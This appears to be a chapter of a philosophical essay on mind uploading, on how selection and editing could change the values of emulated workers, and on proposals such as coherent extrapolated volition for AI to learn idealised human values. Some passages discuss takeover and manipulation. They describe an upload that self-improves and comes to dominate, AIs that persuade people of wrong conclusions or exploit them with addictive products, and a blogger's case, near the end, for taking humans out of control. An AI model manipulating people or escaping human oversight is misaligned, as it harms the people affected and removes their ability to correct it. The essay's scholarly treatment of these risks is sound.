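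Employers would want copies of only the best workers. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) puts the number of people worth copying at a few hundred, while Oesterheld puts it at about a thousand. Each person's copies would form a "clan", and few biological humans could compete with them for jobs. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, employers would copy successful teams whole and copy workers at their most productive age, around fifty in subjective years. For a small task, an em would create a "spur", a copy that works for perhaps a couple of hours and then ends.

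Hanson believes that attitudes change less because of moral progress than people think, and more because people adapt to new situations, so he expects ems to have values that would trouble us. The software engineer Joe Strout, in *Practical Implications of Mind Uploading* (2014), expects uploaded people to differ from us only superficially. They would travel at the speed of light and change their shape at will, but they would still love their families, work hard and take breaks. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Strout describes what happens to a person after uploading, whereas Hanson is mostly concerned with which people would have the most copies.

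### Errors in the scan and the loss of a body

As part of his work on whether distant civilisations could cooperate, Oesterheld listed values that Hanson's scenario would favour. Errors in the scan could make the values of emulated brains differ from ours. Even if the copy were perfect, their values could come to differ through the loss of the body, selection among copies, or deliberate editing.

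*Under What Conditions Would You Upload* (2016) warns that the first uploads may well be imperfect. Electrical stimulation of one small brain area can make a cautious patient impulsive. A scan that misjudged the strength of the same circuits might have a similar effect, and every later copy would contain the same error. An employer might prefer the faulty version if the error had made the worker more obedient. But nobody knows how large an error would have to be to alter a value, or which values are most at risk.

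Losing the body would matter even after a flawless scan. Ems don't fall ill or need to eat, although a program could simulate the taste of dinner. Marta would stop making choices for the sake of her health once she had no heart or lungs to look after, though she might still say that health came first. Her father would matter to her as before, but she would need a robot body or a screen to keep him company at dinner.

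Oesterheld's list includes several effects of this kind:

- **Nature.** Ems could visit virtual parks cheaply and would not fear that destroying nature would kill them. If this fear is the main reason people protect nature, ems would care about it much less.
- **Animals.** Ems would have no reason to farm animals or test drugs on them. People tend to adjust their beliefs to suit what they do, so ems might care more about animals than we do.
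- **Children.** Most ems would have none, which might make them more compassionate towards others.
- **Space travel.** A fast-thinking em would experience a journey to another planet as taking ages, so exploring space would lose some of its appeal.

The claim about nature depends heavily on the assumption in its "if" clause. Many people want to save forests they will never visit or depend on, and a perfect copy of such a person would start with the same wish. The claim about animals is no stronger, because someone who never thinks about animals might become indifferent to them instead.

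*Under What Conditions Would You Upload* mentions a strong commitment to having a human body as a good reason to refuse uploading. If the people who care most about bodily life refused for this reason, they would be missing from the em population from the start, even if uploading changed nobody.

### Selection among copies

An em who is willing to make spurs can take on more work than one who refuses, and so can afford more lasting copies. Suppose that 10 ems out of 1,000 are willing and 990 refuse. In each round of copying, the willing group grows by 10% and the other by 5%. After $n$ rounds, the willing group's share of the population is

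$$s_n = \frac{0.01 \times 1.10^n}{0.01 \times 1.10^n + 0.99 \times 1.05^n}$$

| Rounds | Share willing to make short-lived copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 150 | 92% |
| 200 | 99% |

After 99 rounds, or just over eight years if a round takes a month, there are about 125,000 willing ems and 124,000 who refuse. The group that refuses has grown 125-fold, but its view has gone from nearly universal to a minority one. The population's values have drifted even though no em has changed its mind. Tests of fidelity would miss this drift, because every em would still match the person it came from.

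The growth rates are invented, but any lasting growth advantage would eventually have the same effect, provided that copies kept the values of their originals. Human families pass on values much less reliably, because children disagree with their parents, and more slowly, because children take decades to have children of their own.

The strongest predictions on Oesterheld's list rest on selection, which would favour emulated brains that consider a life with little leisure worth living, and those that want many copies of themselves. They would probably still want at least one copy to survive, but the end of any particular copy would trouble them less. They might come to regard the whole clan of copies as what matters morally, much as some people care about preserving a species even at the expense of individual animals.

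Another reason ems could become more attached to work is that employers would usually create each one to fill a particular job and end or retire it afterwards, so the job would be the reason it existed. Oesterheld suggests that ems might therefore have less need for ethical causes to give their lives meaning. They might also be less likely to resent having been created, because the em who agreed to the job had the same values as the copy that has to do it.

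Selection would begin before anybody made a spur, when companies chose whom to scan. The reviewer on Econlib thinks Hanson underestimates this. If companies can copy anyone they like, they should choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Much of Hanson's detailed account of em society would then be roughly the opposite of the truth. On this view, we could learn little about what would become of ordinary human values even from perfect copies, because companies would have excluded most of those values at the start. A related assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, objects that Hanson assumes throughout his analysis, without saying so, that ems are as human as his readers.

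### How much the predictions are worth

The predictions differ in how much they assume.

| Value | Predicted change | Main cause | Where the prediction could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | Weaker | Selection | Laws could limit copying or working hours |
| Fear of a copy's ending | Weaker | Selection | Too few people might be able to accept it |
| Attachment to work | Stronger | Selection, and creation for one job | Copies might resent a job they cannot leave |
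| Care for nature | Weaker | Loss of the body | People may value nature for its own sake |

The first two predictions are the most solid because they depend only on strong competition and on some people already having the attitudes it rewards. The prediction about nature depends on a theory of why people care about nature.

Other items on Oesterheld's list conflict with each other. Most ems would have the outlook of people of about fifty or older, who tend to support war less than the young do. But ems would also be poor, and Hanson thinks poverty would return them to the values of farming societies, which are more comfortable with war. Farming societies are also less bothered by violence towards animals, contrary to the earlier prediction. An em's poverty would involve neither hunger nor disease, though, so it might not affect values as a bad harvest does. Religious people seem to be more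 productive but less innovative, so it is unclear whether employers would favour them.

Oesterheld warns that such arguments should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most. This seems right for most of the list, but perhaps too cautious about selection in an economy with no limits on copying.

### Editing values on purpose

An employer who could edit an em's mind would not have to wait for selection. Oesterheld mentions that someone might make ems especially thoughtful or friendly. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that editing could also help people break an addiction or protect their ideals against momentary temptation. An emulated Marta might ask to be made more patient with her father.

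They also describe how editing could go wrong. A person may fail to foresee a drawback and then not want to reverse the change, because her new motives make her want to keep it. Employers, religious authorities or relatives may pressure her to accept an edit. Because copies are exact, an attacker could also experiment on one until he found a way to manipulate it, then use the method on the whole clan.

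One suggested safeguard is to let a saved earlier copy of a mind judge later edits. Suppose Marta stores a copy of herself before an edit. A month later, someone wakes the copy, shows it how the edited Marta now lives, and lets it approve or veto the change. This is better than asking the edited Marta, who may be pleased for the wrong reasons, and it lets her enforce her old standards without relying on her daughter.

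But the saved copy would preserve Marta's mistakes about herself as well as her values. If she made it while she still believed that health came first, it might veto an edit that gave her more time with her father. She would also have to ask a copy of herself to wake up, give a verdict and perhaps stop existing, and she might be unwilling to ask that.

### Rules for copying minds

Oesterheld tentatively expects more regulation than Hanson does, and regulation could prevent much of the selection. Bostrom and Shulman argue that regulation should prevent it. If nobody regulates copying, they say, whatever reproduces best in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and voters. They want rules against creating minds that would not have good enough lives.

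Mild rules would only slow the process. Suppose a tax on short-lived copies cuts the willing group's growth from 10% to 6% a round. The two groups would still become equal in size, but after about 485 rounds instead of 99. With monthly rounds, that would take about forty years, which gives a society time to notice and respond. To stop the change, a government would have to remove the willing group's whole growth advantage.

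Consent is not a sufficient safeguard either. Bostrom and Shulman point out that one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes digital minds that live much like slaves, perhaps because someone selected them for liking it. This weakens endorsement as a test of whether a life is good. Each worker might sincerely accept her life after long reflection, but so many copies of her would exist because she was the kind of person who would accept it. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want to avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their creation.

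Copying would also let people manufacture voters. Bostrom and Shulman think governments would have to regulate the mass production of minds or change the rule of one person, one vote. A forum essay, *3. Uploading*, proposes giving each original biological person one vote, shared among all their copies. In the worked example, the 125,000 willing ems would still have 10 votes in total and the other group would have 990, so selection could not decide elections, although it would still determine who did half the work.

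Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcement would require society to monitor privately owned computers, because their owners could otherwise copy or abuse minds unseen. They suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memory of everything else. A single country's rules might not last, however, if its neighbours allowed unlimited copying and grew faster. Oesterheld mentions that ruthless countries could even gain an advantage by scanning children, who adapt to the em world more easily.

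### Why a faithful copy could still be dangerous

*3. Uploading* argues that ems would be dangerous even if the rules worked and each em kept exactly the values of the person it came from, because having human values is different from caring about other people's. It cites Stalin, whose desires were human enough, and the need for police and locks in every large society. Its ideal AI would have no selfish desires and would want only what was best for people, a standard that even very good parents do not meet.

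Ordinary selfishness is manageable because people have roughly similar abilities. But an em might think much faster than its neighbours, back itself up, copy itself and improve its own mind. The essay warns that the winner of a race to self-improve could dominate everyone else, including the other uploads, and that even a very moral person with these abilities might become an interfering autocrat.

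Marta's best-established value, her love for her father, shows how this could happen without malice. She gives him more weight than strangers, which does no harm when she is deciding how to spend an evening. But a perfect scan would preserve that partiality, and if a much faster and cleverer Marta ran the region's hospitals, she might put him at the top of every waiting list.

The essay's main evidence is the record of autocrats, which it notes may be a biased sample. People who fight their way to power probably differ from most of us, and many people handle modest power decently. But the first people uploaded might not be typical either, especially if they were the richest or most ambitious. The danger also depends on unequal abilities. A million ems of similar speed and intelligence could restrain one another much as people do now, provided they did not all belong to the same clan.

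*3. Uploading* concludes that people need trustworthy AI before they can safely upload, since only a legal system run by an AI cleverer than the cleverest upload could keep order. A commenter suggests editing and monitoring an uploaded human instead, because researchers would have complete access to its brain. The commenter admits that this would mean enslaving a humanlike mind. Editing the upload would also give up the aim of copying someone's values intact. The essay's warning also applies to proposals to use emulated people to work out what humanity should value.

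### Whether there would be anyone to hold the values

An em could give Marta's answers, give her father as much weight as she does and accept the same values after reflection, without having any experiences. Nobody would then enjoy the evenings with him or miss them when they ended. A whole economy of such ems could keep acting on human values without those values mattering to anyone in it. Whether the em would be the original Marta matters less here, because even a new person could care about Marta's father.

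Competition would not necessarily preserve consciousness. Employers pay for finished work, so they would have no commercial reason to prefer a conscious emulation to an unconscious one that did the same work more cheaply.

Chalmers argues that a good enough emulation would be conscious. He imagines engineers replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did, so that her behaviour never changes. There are three possibilities:

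1. **Her consciousness vanishes suddenly.** Replacing one neuron, or a tiny part of one, would then have to make the difference between rich experience and none.
2. **It fades gradually.** Halfway through, she would describe bright colours while hardly experiencing any, even though her reasoning was working normally.
3. **It stays as it was.**

Chalmers finds the first two implausible and accepts the third. An emulation organised in the same way should then be conscious too. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

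The argument relies on a judgement of what is plausible, and some patients with brain damage fail to notice that they have gone blind. Chalmers can answer that these patients' brains no longer work normally, whereas the person in his example has no such fault.

The philosopher John Searle held a biological view, on which consciousness depends on what brains physically do. He thought a simulated brain would not produce experience, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet. Massimo Pigliucci, who also defends a biological view, denies that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, but he does not claim that only living tissue could ever be conscious.

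Schneider proposes a *chip test* to find out whether a given kind of chip can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace part of a volunteer's brain that contributes to conscious experience with a chip, then check whether she had lost anything, such as part of her visual field. If she had, they could try other designs. Success would suggest that chips of that kind can support consciousness, and repeated failures would suggest that they cannot.

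A perfect chip would send the rest of her brain the same signals as the tissue it replaced, so she would report that nothing was missing whether or not this was true. A report of loss would be more informative, although it might only mean that the chip was badly made. Even a convincing success with a chip in a living brain might not settle whether software on an ordinary computer could be conscious.

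The philosopher Nicholas Agar recommends refusing to upload while it remains uncertain whether an upload would be conscious. He calls his argument "Searle's Wager", after Pascal's wager about God. If Searle is right, people who let a machine replace their brain die and leave behind something that experiences nothing. If Searle is wrong, they gain from uploading, but perhaps not much more than they could have gained from excellent medicine while staying biological. A reviewer of the essay collection *Intelligence Unbound* doubts that this will persuade enthusiasts, whose values may already differ so much from Agar's that they would weigh the gains and losses differently.

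Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider beings that could get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources, and think that uploaded people might share some of this ability. If they are right, a ban on conscious ems could also do harm by preventing a great many good lives. Olle Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, reviewed the questions about consciousness, identity and society and found it as unclear as ever whether people should work towards uploading.

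## Letting a machine work out what people would value on reflection

Marta talked to a friend for a weekend and found out that her father mattered more to her than her health. Some AI researchers have proposed that a machine do something similar for everybody. It would estimate what people would value if they knew more and had longer to think, and then act on that estimate. If that worked, nobody would have to know their own values first, because the machine would work them out.

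This approach is usually called indirect normativity. Designers specify an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing the values in directly (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended looking to people's ideal preferences because human values are too complex to specify easily.

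Unlike a digital twin, a machine that aimed at Marta's idealised values would sometimes have to contradict her, and it would succeed if she accepted the correction after reflection. In an example from LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this discussion, a friend asks for orange juice when the fridge contains only lemonade. Someone who brings him the lemonade is acting on what he would have asked for if he had seen inside the fridge.

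### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known version of this idea. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to ask for box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*.

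He proposed that the first superintelligent AI should act on the volition of all humankind, which he defined in a sentence with eight parts:

- **Knew more.** Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **Thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
- **Were more the people we wished we were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
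- **Had grown up farther together.** People change one another's minds, so the machine would have to model them in company, not alone in a padded cell.
- **Converges rather than diverges.** Where people's future wishes depend on choices they have yet to make, the machine should leave the options open.
- **Cohere rather than interfere.** The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who share it. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.
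- **Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.** Before working out what Fred wants, the machine asks which of his desires he would want it to count.
- **Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.** The machine may rewrite or replace the whole procedure if that is what people would want.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's volition is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when a person would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Marta's discovery about her father was a short distance away, since she accepted it within a weekend. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before she accepted it. At a long distance, she would find her own volition incomprehensible.

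He wanted the machine to be more cautious about promoting anything as the distance grew, but still to take warnings into account. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

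Yudkowsky meant all of this as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure mainly for finding out which procedure people would prefer. He therefore thought that the programmers would not have to get everything right at once. This is also why he extrapolated humanity as a whole rather than each person separately. A collective procedure could hand control to individuals, but starting with individuals would permanently fix the programmers' rules for how people may affect one another.

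Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a judge today could mistakenly veto a better future because it looked repugnant, just as an American from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage. He did not settle the question, and he described the essay as already out of date when he published it.

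### Christiano's simulated thinker

Yudkowsky left the actual method of extrapolation as "something complicated". Eight years later the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define a goal precisely enough to write it down. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, gives the outline:

1. Make a mathematical model of one human brain.
2. Describe an imaginary environment in which that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. In Christiano's version, the person also has an enormously powerful computer.
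3. Let $U$ be the utility function, a scoring of possible outcomes, that the person finally settles on.
4. Build an AI whose goal is to maximise $U$.

Nobody has to run the simulation. The essay compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which has an exact value although nobody can count them. An AI could reason about $U$ the way we reason about each other. We can be fairly sure that Marta would not conclude, even after centuries, that the world should consist of paperclips, and an AI could be sure of this long before it knew the rest of her conclusions. The proposal therefore requires a good definition of a person's brain, but not a working emulation.

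In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

The main difference from Yudkowsky's plan is that one person does the thinking. She could use the computer to simulate other people and argue with them, but she alone would choose whom to simulate.

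*Human arguments and AI control* considers a standard by which an action is good if a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AI systems would write the explanations. This is much easier to put into practice than centuries of reflection, but a system trained to write compelling explanations might also learn to persuade people of bad conclusions.

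### What a better-informed self would want for someone

Philosophers had discussed a similar idea for decades, and LessWrong lists John Harsanyi and Peter Railton among the forerunners. The simplest form of the idea is that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to have it. Railton's example from 1986 is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

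The words "as they are" prevent a silly result. A Marta who already knew the state of her heart wouldn't want a check-up for herself, but she would want the actual Marta, who doesn't know, to have one.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI, examines a general form of the theory that he calls *idealising subjectivism*. On this theory, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The "because" means that the better-informed Marta's attitudes make the thing valuable for Marta; she isn't discovering a value it already had. If two equally well-informed Martas disagree, no further fact shows which of them is right.

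### The same two arguments in a different order

Such a disagreement is easy to construct. Suppose the job that earlier tied with Marta's present one, at +3 for money and −1 for time with her father, is in another city. Her weights are still 1 for money and 3 for her father. Before deciding, she hears two arguments:

- **Time.** Her father may not live much longer, and she can't make up the missed evenings later, whereas she can always earn more money. On its own, this would raise the weight she gives him by 1.
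- **Guilt.** Much of what feels like devotion is guilt, and guilt is a bad guide to how to live. On its own, this would lower the weight by 1.

The argument she hears first affects how she takes the other. If she has already accepted the argument about time, she hears the one about guilt as an excuse for leaving him. If she has already accepted the argument about guilt, she hears the one about time as an attempt to make her feel guilty. Either way, the second argument has only a quarter of its normal force.

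| Order | Weight on father after the first argument | After both | Total for the job | Marta's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, then guilt | 4 | 3.75 | −0.75 | Stays |
| Guilt, then time | 2 | 2.25 | +0.75 | Takes the job |

Both versions of Marta know the same facts and have heard the same arguments, yet each can explain where the other went wrong. A machine that tried to work out what Marta would want after hearing everything would get two answers.

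A defender could reply that the effect of order is a bias, and that a better process would correct it. If Marta gave both arguments their full force, the weight would return to 3, and the two options would tie again. But people don't regard every effect of order as a bias. Someone who has brought up a child hears arguments for staying childless differently from before, and few parents would want a machine to remove that difference before asking what they value. Somebody has to decide whether the effect in Marta's case is a bias. Carlsmith thinks such differences might survive even if a person eventually learned everything, because an early book or friendship can change what she makes of all the later ones.

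### Whether one person could be fully informed

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that a fully informed viewpoint is possible. To compare the lives open to her, Marta would have to know what each is like from the inside, and written reports might not convey that. She could try living them one after another, but her memories of the earlier lives would distort her experience of the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what other options society offers. Someone who remembers living in New York cannot experience Amish life as that person does.

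Marta might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that she would then have many viewpoints, each including an opinion of the others, and no obvious way to judge between them. The shock of remembering all the lives might also drive her mad.

Connie Rosati added, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that information affects people differently depending on their character. A restless person and a placid one can learn the same facts about village life and respond differently, and no single character is suited to appreciating every life. Engineers might alter Marta until she could appreciate them all, but Rosati asks why the actual Marta should care what this altered person wants for her.

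One reply is that a machine could model thousands of Martas, each familiar with a few lives, and act only where nearly all of them agreed. Yudkowsky's coherence requirement works similarly across different people. Requiring agreement probably suits decisions such as whether Marta should drink poisoned water, but it gives no answer about the job. Another reply is to supply only the relevant information. Carlsmith asks what would make information relevant, since that seems to depend on the person's values, which the machine is supposed to find out.

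### Why Carlsmith doubts that idealisation settles much

Carlsmith develops Rosati's question by imagining a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for, though it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. It probably isn't conscious. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has become an alien with his name.

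It would help to know which process of idealisation is the right one, and Carlsmith looks for it in three places.

The first is the facts. Full information would correct ordinary mistakes, such as Fred's about the diamond, but Marta would still not know how to settle a conflict between things she wants for their own sake, or how much weight to give her intuitions against a neat general principle.

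The second is the person's present attitudes. The machine could idealise Marta in whatever way she now prefers. But she may be as confused or wrong about this as about everything else. Some people would choose a process that locked in their current beliefs before they had learned anything.

The third is the attitudes she would have after being idealised, which is circular because it already assumes a process for idealising her. Her approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

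Checking the process more thoroughly does not solve the problem. Suppose the standard is what ten copies of Marta would conclude after a thousand years, with other copies checking every step. Someone can always ask why it isn't a hundred copies or a billion years. Wherever the process stops, its conclusion might rest on a mistake that a longer process would have caught.

Carlsmith considers the possibility that most reasonable processes converge in the end, or that they may at least agree about a lot. Almost none of his possible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if they disagree about the mirrors. A commenter on the essay suggests taking "baby steps", in which each slightly improved self chooses the next improvement. This seems sensible for removing obvious faults, but the commenter accepts that even the simplest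 step involves a judgement about values, and that the hard questions return once those faults are gone.

Carlsmith himself concludes that idealised selves are advisers without final authority. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to become that person, borrowing from Chang's idea that commitment can settle a hard choice. Both Martas in the table may be accurate forecasts, but on this view the actual Marta still has to decide which to become.

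### Dai on values outside familiar conditions

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that human values may fail in the same way, a problem that would remain even if philosophers agreed on the theory. An AI that tried to help might offer people something like a video game but much more addictive, or find moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AIs might do this on purpose, to win people over to their owners' causes.

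Christiano's thinker would spend centuries alone with a computer of almost unlimited power, which is about as unfamiliar a situation as any we can imagine. Isolation would protect her from propaganda, but it would also remove everyone who might tell her that she was becoming strange. Some people behave well partly because they want their neighbours to respect them, and it is hard to know what would be left of their values after three hundred years alone. Designers could add companions, but companions could manipulate her, and a group can talk itself into a bad idea as easily as a person can.

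LessWrong deals with manipulation by counting only arguments that do not "hack" the brain, which requires a way to recognise the ones that do. One possible sign, which Carlsmith discusses, is that the method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion, as hypnosis might. But love for one's family has the same feature. Marta would have come to love a different father if she had grown up with him, and nobody thinks that makes her love brainwashing. The test would also miss some manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists, and finds it unclear whether an ideal process would include reading it.

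### What someone would still have to know

Under either proposal, Marta could be completely wrong about health and still get a good result. But somebody would need other knowledge to choose who does the reflecting, how to improve them and when to stop.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these engineering decisions involve moral ones. For example, a programmer might leave hunger out of the simulated brain because people think worse and give less when they are hungry. Yet having been hungry is part of what makes people care about others who are hungry. The length of the simulation may matter just as much, and nobody has reliable intuitions about whether a person's values are better after two hundred years of thought or four hundred.

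Yudkowsky tries to limit how much the programmers' own values count. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists building the AI and asks what advice he would give them if they honestly wanted to avoid a catastrophe. He would tell them to distrust their present opinions and include everybody in the extrapolation. They would give him the same advice, so he should take it. This is a good argument against writing one group's moral code into the machine. It gives less reason to prefer one way of extrapolating everybody's values over another, and Yudkowsky concedes that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results.

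If Marta were choosing a process for herself, she would have to know which ways of changing her mind she trusts. Most people know something about this. She may trust a conclusion she reached with an old friend more than one she reached alone at three in the morning. Listing the methods she trusts would demand less of her than giving a full account of her values, but a mistake would do more damage. If she misjudged how much she values health, only that entry in the account would be wrong. A bad method of reflection could corrupt every value she examined with it, and she would probably approve of the result.

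How much of what Marta values would survive also depends on whose wishes the machine starts with. If it started with all of humanity's, it would act mainly on what most people's wishes had in common, and her attachment to her father would have little influence. Yudkowsky's answer is to use humanity's volition to choose a few general rules that people can understand, not to manage individual lives. Marta would then be free to protect her evenings with her father herself.

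### Postponing irreversible choices

Other philosophers want people to do the reflecting themselves, in real life. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that once humanity had made itself safe from extinction, it should begin a *long reflection*, a period of perhaps centuries in which people work out what future they want before taking steps they can't undo, such as settling other galaxies or redesigning human nature. William MacAskill has defended the same idea. They ask only that nobody make such choices for good before people have thought about them, and don't expect everyone to stop work and study ethics.

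This improves on a simulated thinker because people would see where the reflection was going and could object along the way. They would also change slowly, alongside others, in conditions closer to those in which their values developed. Several lines of moral thought could continue side by side, so if people in one country happened to hear the arguments in an unlucky order, that would not decide the matter for everyone.

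Hanson objects that a long delay would require something like a world government to stop everyone from making large changes, and that such a government might never agree to end the delay. Values could also drift during those centuries through fashion or propaganda. Waiting is itself irreversible for some people. Marta could put off the job for a few years to think about it, but her father might die in the meantime.

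Christiano designed his proposal partly for a world without this time, in which someone is about to build a powerful AI and has to give it some goal. The two ideas could also be combined. Yudkowsky thought a machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so an early system might do little except block irreversible steps while people made up their own minds. It would still need a definition of "irreversible", since nearly every large decision rules out some options.

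### Recent tests and revisions

Researchers have begun to test small steps of reflection, though no experiment can show what humanity would want after centuries of thought. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot ask 500 Americans how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot then asked about the reasons for their answers until it could describe a value they recognised. Other participants judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", whose arrows point towards the values that people considered wiser.

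Each arrow is a small extrapolation that people have endorsed, and in Yudkowsky's terms the distances are short. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, but in Fell's study of household energy agents, satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), whose contributors include Edelman and Zhi-Xuan, takes the idea further by proposing that AI systems and institutions represent values in enough detail to separate lasting ones from passing preferences and to apply them in new situations. This is a research programme, and no one has yet shown that such a system would handle a new situation as the people whose values it represents would on reflection.

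In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that we should not expect most people to reach the same correct moral views through reflection and act on them, even with advanced AI to help them think. They place more hope in bargains between people who still disagree. If they are right, a procedure that acts only on agreement will have little to act on, and much will depend on how things are divided between people who disagree.

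Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, draws nearly the opposite lesson in a guest post for the research group Forethought. He wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that explicitly consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than locking in present values or keeping humans in control. His plan avoids making anyone's mistakes permanent, including Marta's. But two such AIs could end up disagreeing as much as the two Martas if they considered the same arguments in different orders, and people who had given up control could no longer choose between them.
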